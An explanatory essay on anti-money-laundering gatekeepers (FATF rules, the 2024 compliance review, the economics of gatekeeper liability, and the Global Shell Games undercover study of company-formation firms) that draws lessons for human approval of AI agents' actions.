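# What anti-money-laundering gatekeepers show about requiring human approval of AI agent actions

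## What gatekeepers are legally required to do

Money laundering is the handling of criminal proceeds so that they appear to have a lawful source. Someone who takes a bribe, for example, might move the money through companies, accounts and purchases until it is hard to trace. Much of this work requires professionals to form the companies, draft the contracts and record the sales. Since 2003, the international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) have asked countries to make these professionals check their clients, turn away business they cannot account for and report their suspicions to the state. FATF is an intergovernmental body that also evaluates how well countries apply its standards. A gatekeeper is a private professional whose service a client needs and whom the law obliges to check, refuse or report that client. Lawmakers and companies have begun to ask people to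 play a similar role for artificial intelligence by approving AI agents' actions in advance. The gatekeeper rules offer two decades of experience with this kind of duty.

### A company buys a flat

Suppose a businessman living abroad wants to buy a €900,000 flat in a country such as Germany, where the sale of a home needs a notary's deed. He wants a company to own the flat. He may have lawful reasons, such as inheritance, tax or sharing the cost with partners. Or the money may be stolen, and he may want the land register to show the company's name instead of his own.

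He goes first to a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients and supplies them with addresses, directors and paperwork. It sells him a shell company, which exists legally but has no staff or trade of its own. For a further fee, it may find him a nominee director, a person registered as director who acts on someone else's instructions. Most countries allow both. Before forming the company, the provider must carry out client due diligence, which means checking who the client is, who is behind the client and what the business is for. It asks for his passport and verifies it. It must then identify the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company. Many countries count anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares, and anyone who controls the company by other means. If the shares will belong to a second company that is owned by a trust, the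 provider must trace the ownership until it reaches an individual. If the businessman holds high public office, or is a close relative of someone who does, he is a "politically exposed person". The provider must then also establish where his wealth comes from, and a senior manager must approve him as a client.

The new company instructs a lawyer to handle the purchase. The lawyer must carry out the same checks again on the company and the man behind it, because the rules cover lawyers when they buy property for a client, though not when they defend one in a criminal court. More information is available by this stage, including the price, whether a bank is lending, and which account the money will come from. A payment from an unconnected firm in a third country ought to prompt questions.

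The last gatekeeper is the civil-law notary, a publicly appointed lawyer whose deed the law requires for certain transactions, including many property sales and company formations. The notary identifies the person who comes to sign, confirms that this person is authorized to bind the company, and establishes who the beneficial owner is.

Each of the three must keep copies of what they gathered, for at least five years after the business ends under the FATF standard. If the checks cannot be completed, each must refuse the work, whether that means forming a company, accepting an engagement or preparing a deed. If they suspect that the money comes from crime, they must file a suspicious transaction report, a confidential report to the state's financial intelligence unit. Telling the client about the report, known as tipping off, is an offence in many countries. Reporting and refusing are separate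 duties, so a gatekeeper who has reported a deal may often complete it once the authorities have had time to object.

Three checks on one purchase can weaken one another. The FATF's *Horizontal Review of Gatekeepers' Technical Compliance Related to Corruption* (2024), which compares the laws of FATF members, warns that a client who comes through one professional may face less scrutiny from the next, who wrongly assumes that someone has already vetted him. The businessman's company looks respectable because it has a registered address, a director and a law firm, and he has paid for all three. The review also cites a World Bank and United Nations study of 150 cases of grand corruption, of which 128 involved shell companies. Because the study covers only known corruption cases, it does not show what share of shell companies serve a crime, and a gatekeeper who forms hundreds of them a year will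 mostly be dealing with honest people.

### The FATF Recommendations

Three of the FATF's forty Recommendations contain most of these duties.

Under Recommendation 22, gatekeepers must carry out the client checks that the FATF first wrote for banks. They must identify the client and the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the business, monitor the relationship throughout, keep records and take extra care with politically exposed persons. The recommendation covers lawyers, notaries and accountants only when they do certain kinds of work for a client, chiefly buying and selling property, managing money or accounts, and creating or running companies.

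Recommendation 23 adds the duty to report suspicious transactions and the ban on tipping off. It also requires internal controls, meaning a compliance officer, careful hiring, staff training and an independent audit of whether the system works. The audit is awkward for a lawyer who practises alone, and the FATF found that national laws leave it out more often than any other control.

Under Recommendation 28, governments must name a supervisor for each profession. The supervisor may be a public agency or a professional body such as a bar association. Governments must also keep criminals from entering the profession, give the supervisor power to inspect and punish, and focus its work where the risk is highest.

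*Legal Professionals as Dirty Money Gatekeepers* (Tilahun, 2020) divides the duties differently, separating the relatively passive work of due diligence from active cooperation with the state, which covers keeping records for it and reporting clients to it. Professionals object much more strongly to active cooperation than to a nuisance like checking a passport, because informing on a client can look like changing sides.

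A FATF Recommendation binds lawyers and notaries only once a country writes it into law. The FATF tries to persuade countries to do this by publishing evaluations of them and lists of those with weak systems.

### How the three professions differ

The rules treat corporate service providers, lawyers and notaries almost alike, but their positions differ in ways that affect what each one's checks can achieve.

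| | Corporate service provider | Lawyer | Civil-law notary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The client, often a fixed fee for each company and year | The client, by the hour or by the deal | A party to the deal, usually the buyer, in many countries at a tariff set by law |
| Can the client avoid them? | Yes, through another provider, another country, or in many places by filing the papers alone | Often, through another lawyer or none | Not where the law demands a deed, though the client can usually choose the notary |
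| What they see | Identity papers, an ownership chart and a stated purpose | The terms of the deal, and often the source of the money and the reasons for the structure | The final deed, the price, the signatories and the company's papers |
| What secrecy they owe | Ordinary business confidentiality | Professional secrecy or legal privilege, which limits the duty to report | Professional secrecy, alongside a public office and a duty of impartiality |

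In all three columns, the side whose conduct is in question pays the gatekeeper. A fixed tariff keeps notaries from competing on price, but a notary who turns clients away still earns less than one who does not. How much a refusal achieves depends on the second row. A businessman refused by one corporate service provider can write to another the same afternoon, while the sale of a flat that a notary refuses cannot go through until another notary agrees to it.

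The table's columns overlap in practice. Corporate service providers have no common licence or qualification, and the FATF describes the sector as "activity based" as opposed to "credential based". A law firm that forms companies is doing the work of a corporate service provider. A provider that supplies a client company's director or runs its bank account sees far more than identity papers, since the provider's own employee may be signing the payments.

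Lawyers have fought hardest over secrecy. The FATF standard exempts them from reporting what they learn under professional secrecy or privilege, and lets each country decide what that covers. Bar associations argue that any duty to report damages the right to a fair trial by making clients distrust their lawyers. This argument has won in some courts, including Canada's Supreme Court in 2015. Tilahun studied the associations' own papers and concluded that two other concerns drive much of the resistance, particularly in North America: the profession's public image and its power to govern itself. When the FATF invited the professions to help draft guidance in 2007, the lawyers wanted to be dealt with apart from casinos and estate agents, and asked for evidence that money launderers used lawyers at all. Tilahun does not call these concerns invalid. The FATF replies that most of its members have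 imposed the rules on lawyers without encroaching on privilege. That is good evidence that legislatures can write such rules, but a survey of statutes cannot show whether clients confide less in their lawyers afterwards.

### The 2024 review of gatekeeper laws

The FATF published its comparison in July 2024, scoring each member country on selected parts of Recommendations 22, 23 and 28 as they apply to lawyers and notaries, accountants, corporate service providers and estate agents. The average score was 74%, more than twenty years after members committed to the standard. Over half scored above 80%, and Luxembourg and Portugal reached 100%.

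Dondoli's *Horizontal Review indicates some jurisdictions are still lagging in gatekeeper compliance recommendations* lists the seven members that fell below 50%: Mexico at 48%, Brazil at 42%, Israel at 27%, South Korea at 5%, and the United States, China and Australia at 0%. A zero meant that the country's law imposed none of the duties under review on any of the four groups. The average makes compliance look better than it is, because these seven countries produce 50.89% of the world's economic output and a launderer who can choose among countries needs only one with weak rules.

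The four professional groups scored within a few points of each other. Countries that regulate gatekeepers tend to regulate all of them, including lawyers, and the FATF highlighted this because many people believe that lawyers face lighter rules. The weak areas were laws on client due diligence (68%), laws on internal controls (65%) and, lowest of all, the powers that countries give their supervisors (60%). Corporate service providers had the weakest due diligence requirements of any group, at 63%, although forming companies is the work that most easily hides an owner.

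Pressure from the FATF seems to change statutes. Of 35 members with a completed evaluation, 30 had since taken further steps to regulate gatekeepers. Iceland, South Africa and Türkiye, the only members the FATF had placed under increased monitoring in its latest round, were among the top scorers by 2024. The FATF reads this as proof that public listing works. That is plausible, but a country under scrutiny has reason to make the quickest fixes first, and these are usually changes to the text of a law.

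The scores measure only the law on paper. The review was a desk exercise that "does not analyse effectiveness", and it did not account for how much each requirement matters in a given country. The United Kingdom's 97% therefore doesn't show whether British solicitors ever turn clients away. In a 2022 report on 120 countries and territories, the FATF looked at practice as well and found that gatekeepers generally had a poor to very poor understanding of their risks and regularly failed to reduce them. This is partly because there are so many gatekeepers to supervise. A country may have a few hundred banks but hundreds of thousands of gatekeepers, and a supervisor that does not pick out the risky ones can leave those uninspected for years.

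### Who is covered in 2026

Two of the three zeros are out of date. China's revised anti-money-laundering law, in force since January 2025, imposes duties on law firms, accounting firms and notary offices when they handle property, money or companies for clients.

Australia followed on 1 July 2026. According to *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorism laws cover thousands more businesses*, a statement by the country's financial crime regulator, AUSTRAC, the law now covers lawyers, conveyancers (who handle the legal side of property sales), accountants, estate agents and dealers in precious metals and stones. From that day, each business had to have a compliance programme and a compliance officer, train its staff and be ready to report. AUSTRAC expected the number of businesses it supervises to rise from around 19,000 to close to 100,000.

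Many of these businesses did not enrol with the regulator, AUSTRAC, by the 29 July deadline. Two weeks later, the law firm Hall & Wilcox counted 39,520 enrolments, against a government estimate of 89,557 (*AML/CTF reforms*, 2026). In legal services, 6,450 of an expected 17,059 businesses had enrolled, or 38%. These figures don't show whether the businesses that enrolled were checking their clients properly. The firm suggests that some of the missing businesses may not know about the law, while others may have decided to ignore it, closed, or dropped the regulated work. The estimate may also have been too high. At the end of August AUSTRAC began sending formal demands for information to businesses that seemed to be missing, and by early October it had issued its first fines for failing to enrol. Tse's *AML/CTF* (2026) gives the maximum fine as A$21,840 for a company and A$4,368 for an individual,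 with penalties that mount for each day a business stays unregistered.

The coming change in European Union law will make the rules more uniform, more than it will extend them to new gatekeepers. EU directives have applied to lawyers and notaries since 2001, but directives work through national laws, which differ. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) identifies this fragmentation as the main problem with the existing rules. The regulation will bind gatekeepers directly. Under the regulation's *Article 90 Entry into force and application* (2024), it will apply to most gatekeepers from 10 July 2027, and to football agents and professional football clubs from July 2029.

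In the United States, by contrast, federal law still gives lawyers, accountants and firms that form companies no general duty to check clients for money laundering or to report them. American notaries mainly witness signatures, so they don't do this work either. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 instead required companies themselves to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The FATF raised the country's rating on company ownership from non-compliant to largely compliant in *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (March 2024).

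A year later the Treasury exempted American companies through an interim rule, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) adds that FinCEN will delete the information US persons had already filed. The Treasury argues that reporting burdened millions of law-abiding business owners and that ending it does not compromise national security. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report, but only their foreign owners.

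A separate Treasury rule covered purchases much like the businessman's. It required reports to FinCEN when a company or certain trusts acquired a home without a loan from a lender subject to anti-money-laundering rules. Money Laundering News' *FinCEN's Residential Real Estate Rulemaking Vacated* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down on 19 March 2026, ruling that FinCEN had exceeded its authority. The government has appealed. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* says that the court noted FinCEN had not explained why sales without a mortgage are suspicious as a class, and that nobody has to file reports for now. The businessman could therefore form a company in Delaware and pay for a flat in Miami without a loan, quite possibly without dealing with any lawyer or company agent whom federal law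 requires to ask who he is. Only the banks that carry his money would then be left to ask.

### The counterpart for AI agents

The equivalent for artificial intelligence is a rule that a named person must approve an AI agent's consequential action before the agent carries it out. An AI agent is a system that performs tasks on its own, such as sending messages, changing files or making payments. An action is consequential if its legal, financial or physical effects are hard or impossible to undo, like transferring a large sum or deleting a company's records. The person who decides is the approver, and their recorded approval is a sign-off. In this sense, the provider who accepts the businessman as a client and the notary who completes his deed are approvers too. An approver for AI agents may face many more requests than a notary does, nearly all of them harmless, and may come to look at each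 one less closely, a decline called approval fatigue. But gatekeepers and approvers of AI actions can fail in the same way, by giving approval without making the check that the rule was meant to ensure. The question is when a required approval stops bad acts and when it only records who approved them.

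## When it pays an approver to check

Checking a client takes time and money, and can lose the approver a fee. Approving without checking costs nothing at the time, and usually nothing later, because most clients are honest. Since the 1980s, legal scholars and economists have tried to work out what would make a private professional check anyway. They wrote mostly about auditors, lawyers and underwriters (the investment banks that sell a company's new shares to investors), but much of their reasoning also applies to firms that form companies.

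### Kraakman's conditions

Most of this literature starts from Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman, a law professor at Harvard, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that they did not commit but could have prevented. He focused on people who can disrupt a wrong by withholding their cooperation, such as an accountant who refuses to certify false accounts. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Huang groups Kraakman's conditions for imposing this liability into efficacy, cost and incentive.

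All of them assume that punishing the wrongdoer directly is not enough. Some offenders have no money to pay a fine, and both prison and catching more offenders are expensive. A professional who already meets the client may spot trouble earlier and at lower cost, but this is hard to prove for any particular profession. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) says the duty is justified only if adding it to the liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives.

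Efficacy means that the gatekeeper can recognize misconduct and stop it. Expertise matters, but Kraakman wrote in a later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), that success against deliberate misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around" honest gatekeepers. Notaries do better on this test than corporate service providers, because a client refused by one provider can easily find another.

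The cost condition fails when a check that would reveal the truth costs more than the provider earns from the client. Copying a passport takes minutes, but tracing a payment back through companies in three countries may cost more than the client brings in.

Incentive is the hardest condition to meet. On Huang's reading, a good gatekeeper already has some reason to do its job, so the state can spend less on disciplining it. The reason usually given is reputation. An underwriter that sells shares in a bad company will struggle to sell the next issue, because investors remember. But Gerner-Beuerle argued in *The Market for Securities and Its Regulation Through Gatekeepers* (2009) that reputation works only when the market is competitive and transparent enough for customers to tell careful firms from careless ones. He doubted that auditing met this condition, because four firms audited about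 80% of public companies in the United States and Europe.

Many firms compete to form companies, but reputation works less well there than in underwriting because the people harmed by money laundering, such as the citizens of a country whose minister has taken bribes, are not the firms' customers. A careless underwriter harms the investors it needs to sell to. A company-formation firm known for asking few questions may even attract business. Legal penalties therefore have to supply most of the incentive to check.

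### How likely exposure must be

An invented example can show when a penalty makes checking worthwhile. A corporate service provider charges a fee of 1,000, and 1% of its clients are bad. A check costs 200 and always detects a bad client. If the provider approves a bad client, the approval comes to light with probability *p*, and the provider then pays a penalty of 50,000.

Without checks, the expected penalty on each client is 0.01 × *p* × 50,000. With checks, the provider never pays the penalty, but it spends 200 on every client and turns one in a hundred away, which costs an average of 10 in lost fees. Checking pays only if

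0.01 × *p* × 50,000 > 200 + 10

which means that *p* must exceed 42%. Even with a penalty fifty times the fee, a provider that cares only about money will not check unless it expects more than two in five of its bad approvals to come to light.

The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change, again with invented figures:

| Change to the example | Exposure needed before checking pays |
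|---|---|
| No change | 42% |
| The penalty is 250,000 | 8.4% |
| A check costs 100 | 22% |
| Bad clients pay ten times the usual fee | 60% |
| A check finds only half of the bad clients | 82% |
| The provider has only 20,000 to lose | Checking never pays |
| Only 0.1% of clients are bad | Checking never pays |

The provider with 20,000 to lose illustrates the point in Kraakman's survey that a gatekeeper's assets affect how well liability works. A firm that can shut down isn't deterred by the part of a fine it could never pay. One remedy Kraakman discusses, proposed by the economists Polinsky and Shavell, is criminal sanctions for employees whose limited means protect them from lawsuits.

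When very few clients are bad, careful work by one gatekeeper can remove the next one's reason to check. If the provider catches nine out of ten bad clients, only about 0.1% of those who reach the lawyer are bad, and the lawyer's check no longer pays for itself. If the provider expects the lawyer to check, it may check less carefully too. The FATF warns that each professional may assume someone else has vetted the client, and this can happen even when nobody is lazy or naive. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) criticized earlier theory for assuming either a single gatekeeper or several who could each stop a fraud alone. Tuch argued that the professionals on a deal in practice depend on one another and that gaps open between their tasks, and he proposed rules that would compel them to cooperate.

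Supervisors have little control over whether a bad approval is exposed, because bad approvals tend to surface when the police catch the client. Huang concludes that gatekeepers who must refuse bad business have more reason to check when the state catches more offenders, even if it punishes each one less, because more bad approvals then come to light. For gatekeepers who must report, Huang finds that combining fewer arrests with harsher sentences has an ambiguous effect, because fewer arrests lower the gatekeepers' risk but a harsher sentence makes each report a stronger deterrent.

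Hamdani's *Gatekeeper Liability* (2003) points out that when penalties rise, gatekeepers pass the expected penalties on to clients, and the higher price may drive away honest clients while wrongdoers stay. In the example, if exposure is 40% likely, the provider does better to skip the check and add 200 to everyone's fee. A small trader might give up on forming a company at that price, while someone hiding millions would hardly notice. Hamdani also recognized that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients, which counteracts this effect. But if the penalty is just below the threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile, clients pay more and nobody checks them.

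Laby (2006), in *Differentiating Gatekeepers*, doubted that approvers are as calculating and clear-sighted as all these calculations assume. He distinguished gatekeepers who are meant to be independent of the client, such as auditors, from those who serve the client's ends, such as lawyers. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that unconscious bias makes advisers who serve a client judge less accurately, especially where the law is ambiguous. A larger fine does little to change the decision of an adviser who sincerely believes a client's thin explanation. Laby offered this as a question for further study and did not measure the effect. If he is right, a notary with a duty of impartiality should judge more accurately than the buyer's own lawyer, even if both face the same penalties.

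### Fining the missing check

A supervisor can inspect files without waiting for a scandal and fine the provider for any missing check, whether or not the client turns out to be bad. Suppose the fine is 5,000. A check still costs the provider an average of 210, so checking pays once the chance of inspection exceeds 210 ÷ 5,000, or 4.2%, which is about one file in twenty-four.

The fine is a tenth of the earlier 50,000 penalty, yet the supervisor needs to look at only a tenth as many cases, because the provider risks the fine on every client it fails to check. It risks the larger penalty only on the one client in a hundred who is bad, so the expected penalty is at most 500 per client. Inspection also reaches the provider within a year or two, while a corruption case may take a decade to surface. A supervisor with thousands of firms to cover would understandably prefer inspection.

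However, an inspector sees only a file, which may contain a passport copy, an ownership chart and a line saying that the client is a consultant. The inspector can count these papers quickly, but deciding whether the consultant could plausibly have earned three million would mean repeating much of the check. Suppose that collecting the papers without thinking about them costs 40. Once the chance of inspection passes 0.8%, the provider will collect them and do nothing more. It then satisfies the rule, saves 160 compared with a full check and keeps the bad client's fee. Inspecting every file would not change this, because the papers are always there.

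Checking more carefully can even increase an approver's risk of liability. Kraakman's survey describes the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that a company policing its own staff may choose to discover less if what it finds can make it more likely to be held liable. The same logic applies to client files, because an approver who records a serious doubt and then accepts the client has created evidence that a less curious colleague would not have.

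One response is to stop accepting paperwork as a defence. Partnoy (2001), in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, proposed that gatekeepers pay a share of any damages for securities fraud, however diligent they had been. They could limit the share in advance if they disclosed the limit. But the rule has an effect only when the fraud comes to light, so it runs into the 42% problem again. Securities fraud has investors who lose money and sue, whereas in a laundering case the client is content and the victims may be in another country, unaware that the company exists.

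For some kinds of corporate misconduct, Arlen and Kraakman favoured combining a penalty for failing to monitor with liability for the harm itself, regardless of care. In the example, the fine for failing to monitor would get the papers into the file. The large penalty would then have to outweigh only the remaining 160 of real checking and the 10 in lost fees, and the necessary exposure would fall modestly, from 42% to 34%. Other scholars objected that courts will sometimes misjudge whether a firm took care, making the combined penalties exceed the harm. Kraakman proposed lowering the liability for harm to compensate, but in this example that would weaken the penalty that rewards judgement.

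A company can also pay outside advisers for evidence that it took care. In *Compliance Gatekeepers*, Eckstein and Shapira object to prosecutors treating companies leniently for relying on expert advisers. They would allow this leniency only if the advisers face a real threat of liability or at least have to work transparently.

### Reports that carry no information

Gatekeepers and banks can also protect themselves by reporting too much. Előd Takáts showed how in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the first formal model of money-laundering enforcement. In the model, a bank handles one transaction that may be laundering. It can pay to monitor the transaction, which gives it an imperfect signal, and then decide whether to pay to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed a report, but not how strongly the bank suspected laundering, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines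 the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but not if the bank reports an innocent customer.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 transactions are laundering, and the bank's signal is right nine times in ten. It flags 90 of the dirty transactions and 990 of the clean ones. If the bank reports only these 1,080, one report in twelve concerns laundering. But ten dirty transactions remain among the 8,920 that the signal did not flag, and the bank can't tell which they are. If the fine is heavy enough, even this small risk outweighs the cost of filling in a form, and the bank reports all 10,000 transactions. Only one report in a hundred then concerns laundering, so investigators have the same odds of finding it as they would without any reports.

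As fines rise from zero in the model, prosecutions go up and then fall. With very low fines, the bank doesn't monitor. In a middle range, it monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. Above that range, it reports everything, and prosecutions fall back to where they started. Society is then worse off than with no fines, because the bank pays for monitoring and paperwork that help nobody.

The middle range may not exist. A fine large enough to make the bank monitor may already be large enough to make it report everything. Takáts showed that the range exists only if

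*m* ≤ *c* × (1 − α)(2δ − 1) ÷ (1 − δ)

where *m* is the cost of monitoring, *c* the cost of filing a report, α the share of transactions that are laundering and δ the chance that the signal is right. With the numbers above, monitoring can cost at most about eight times as much as filing. Cheap reporting is therefore a problem, and Takáts suggested charging banks a fee for each report, which the state could return to the industry as a whole. He also concluded that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. The government will investigate serious crimes harder anyway, and this already raises the bank's risk of being caught out.

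American data up to 2004 fit the model. Fines and restitution payments rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more and more reports, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing defensively, whether or not they suspected anything. But these are national totals over a few years, and prosecutors may have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as a change of priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

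Evidence from Italy is less gloomy. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after on-site inspections, using other banks as a control. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some intervention, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This result is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts better reporting when pressure rises from a low level. An increase in reports is therefore not by itself a sign that banks are crying wolf.

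A gatekeeper is more tempted to over-report than to over-refuse. In the company formation example, refusing every client would cost 1,000 per client to avoid an expected penalty of at most 500. Reporting a client takes only the time needed to write the report. The law often lets a gatekeeper complete a deal after reporting it, so a worried gatekeeper may be able to file the report and keep the fee.

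### Loan officers and volume pay

Nobody has run a comparable experiment with notaries or company formation agents, but economists have done so with loan officers, who also approve or refuse applicants based on documents and judgement.

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had experienced loan officers from Indian banks assess real loan applications in a laboratory. The officers made 14,675 decisions under three pay schemes. The first paid them for every loan they approved, the second paid them only for approved loans that performed, and the third also penalized them for defaults. Compared with the second scheme, paying for volume produced more loans of lower quality and cut the profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size. Penalties for default led officers to examine applications more carefully and catch more bad loans, which raised profit by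 up to 3.5%. The number of loans fell only slightly.

Delaying payment weakened the effect. When the researchers paid the officers three months later, measures of the officers' screening effort fell by 5% to 14%. The penalty for accepting a corrupt client may come years later, if at all. The experiment did not test delays that long, but it gives no reason to think they would matter less.

*Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) examines a change in pay at a large American bank. In 2005 the bank moved about half of its small-business loan officers in New England from a fixed salary to pay based on the volume of loans they made. The data cover more than 30,000 applications. Originations rose by 31%, the average loan grew by 15% and officers took half as long to decide. The share of loans that defaulted within twelve months rose by 28%, or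 1.2 percentage points. The bank split the officers by the personnel computer system they happened to be on, not at random. But the two groups had made similar decisions on similar applications the year before, so the change in pay is the most likely cause.

The officers' own risk ratings are the most troubling part of both experiments. In India, officers on volume pay rated loans as safer by up to 0.3 standard deviations, regardless of the loans' quality. At the American bank, ratings improved by about the same amount while defaults went up. An inspector who read only the files would have concluded that the officers on volume pay were choosing better borrowers, and would have had no reason to fine them under a rule against missing paperwork.

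People who approve loans and people who approve clients both gather information that nobody else sees, turn it into a rating or a file note, and often earn more by saying yes. A company formation agent who charges a fixed fee per company is in effect paid by volume. The formation agent's position is worse than the loan officer's because a bank loses money on bad loans, which gives its managers a reason to correct a pay scheme that encourages them, while a firm that forms a company for a launderer keeps the fee and usually loses nothing. Launderers also prepare their papers to satisfy the check more systematically than most business loan applicants do.

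The experiments are therefore good evidence that paying approvers for each approval weakens their judgement. They are weaker evidence that penalties would restore it among gatekeepers. Cole and colleagues could reward and punish officers according to how the loans turned out, and the American bank could count its defaults after a year. But a company that successfully launders money files its annual return and pays its fees on time, so it looks to the provider like any other good client.

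## Experiments with undercover customers

Researchers can test how providers handle bad clients by inventing a client. They then know what the provider ought to notice, and can count how many providers ask about it. This is useful because a provider's own records can't show how often it approves bad clients, and police files contain only the clients the police found.

*Global Shell Games* reports the largest test of this kind. In 2011 and 2012, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to buy a shell company, and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 corporate service providers in 182 countries.

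### The invented consultants

Nobody keeps a worldwide list of firms that form companies, so the researchers searched the web for terms such as "company formation" and "business law" in every country. Of the firms they found, 1,785 were in the United States, 444 in other rich OECD countries, 505 in tax havens and 1,039 in developing countries. They ran one experiment on 1,722 of the American firms and another on the remaining 63 and all the firms in other countries. Each firm received two emails on average.

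In every email, a consultant said he wanted to form a company to limit his liability, reduce his taxes and keep his affairs confidential. The researchers had learned from interviews with providers that these are the most common reasons for forming a company, so the request was ordinary in itself. The consultant also asked what it would cost and, in nearly every version, which identity documents the firm would need.

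The baseline email, called the placebo, came from a consultant in one of eight rich countries with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Under international guidance, providers should take extra care with both of these customers. Other versions kept the low-risk consultant but added a sentence. In some, he mentioned that the FATF requires identification or that breaking its rules can lead to penalties. In some emails to American firms, he wrote that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, enforces the rule. In some emails to firms elsewhere, he offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

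The team assigned the emails to providers at random. Strict and careless firms should then be about equally common among the recipients of each version, so any difference in the answers beyond chance comes from the wording.

Two people classified each reply separately, and a senior researcher settled their disagreements. A reply counted as compliant if the provider asked for a notarized or certified copy of an official photo ID. One firm in St Kitts wanted certified copies of a passport or driving licence and of two utility bills, plus two references. A reply was partly compliant if the provider asked for identification but did not require certification, since uncertified copies are easier to forge. It was non-compliant if the provider offered a company without asking for any identity documents. One American firm needed only a name for the new company. The other two outcomes were a refusal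 and no reply.

The researchers deceived the firms because they doubted that firms would say honestly whether they follow the rules. A later survey supports that doubt. Findley, Laney and colleagues (2017), in *External validity in parallel global field and survey experiments on anonymous incorporation*, questioned the same providers with their consent and got different results from the undercover test. Firms that agree to a survey may differ from the rest, and people tend to give answers that make them look good.

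### Why 48%, 22% and 8.4% can all be right

Of the replies, 48% fell short of the international standard, and 22% asked for no identity document. But in the international experiment, only 8.4% of emails produced an offer that didn't require identity documents.

These percentages have different denominators. The 48% and the 22% are shares of the roughly 2,900 replies that the team classified across the two experiments. The 8.4% is a share of all emails in the international experiment, including the 49.3% that providers ignored. Offers without documents made up 16.5% of international replies. American firms had a similar failure rate per email, 9.2%, but they ignored 77.3% of their emails, so their failure rate per reply was 41.5%.

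The share of all emails matters to someone trying to buy a company, because an ignored email is as useless to him as a refusal. The share of replies is a better measure of whether the firms that want his business follow the rule.

About half of the replies from American firms were refusals, and most of the rest offered to form a company without requiring any documents. Only 10 of the 1,722 firms, or 0.58%, asked for certified identification. The firms that required no documents fell short of an international standard but did not necessarily break any law, because the United States did not regulate firms that form companies.

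Most of the firms that never answered seem likely to have ignored any customer, so their silence is little evidence that they were discreetly turning down suspicious ones and that the rules work better than the replies suggest. The researchers tested this by emailing these firms again under a new low-risk name, asking only whether the firm was still in business and helping customers. Of these firms, 91% internationally and 92% in the United States ignored that email too.

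This test missed firms that answered one email and ignored another. In the international experiment, providers ignored 44.9% of the placebo emails and 58.1% of the terrorism emails. Since the emails were assigned at random, the difference means that about 13 in every 100 terrorism emails went unanswered because of who was asking. Some firms did screen out the most alarming customer by not replying, but this explains less than a quarter of the unanswered terrorism emails.

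### Risky customers, threats and bribes

The table shows the outcomes for each main version as shares of all emails sent. The American rows total slightly less than 100% because the published figures leave out the outcomes of a few emails.

| Email | No documents | Uncertified documents | Certified documents | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **International** | | | | | |
| Placebo | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
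| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Mentions FATF rules | 9.0% | 16.4% | 16.9% | 9.2% | 48.6% |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 49.6% |
| Offers to pay extra | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |
| **United States** | | | | | |
| Placebo | 11.1% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 12.8% | 72.6% |
| Corruption risk | 10.1% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 9.8% | 78.2% |
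| Terrorism risk | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 9.0% | 82.2% |
| Mentions FATF rules | 9.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 11.3% | 76.0% |
| Mentions the IRS | 7.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% | 9.8% | 79.9% |

The procurement adviser from a high-corruption country could get an untraceable company about as easily as the man from Sweden. Findley and colleagues were especially worried that a smaller share of international providers asked the high-risk customer for certified documents (15.2%) than asked the low-risk one (18.9%). Most of that gap, however, comes from firms that didn't reply. Among those that did, 32.7% asked the high-risk customer for certified documents and 34.3% asked the low-risk one. Providers that replied seem to have treated the two men alike, which is still a failure under rules that call for extra scrutiny of the high-risk customer.

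The terrorism email reduced offers without documents by more than a third internationally and by almost half in the United States. But some firms noticed the danger and were still willing to do business. One American provider wrote that the customer's purpose could be a front for funding terrorism, but added that it wouldn't consider the job for less than $5,000 a month. Another offered to form the company anonymously for an extra $25.

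A sentence from the customer explaining the rule made no detectable difference to how strict providers were. Many providers seem to have been unaware of the rule. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a related article on 1,639 firms in 176 countries, mentions a later survey in which roughly 70% of firms did not know the global standards.

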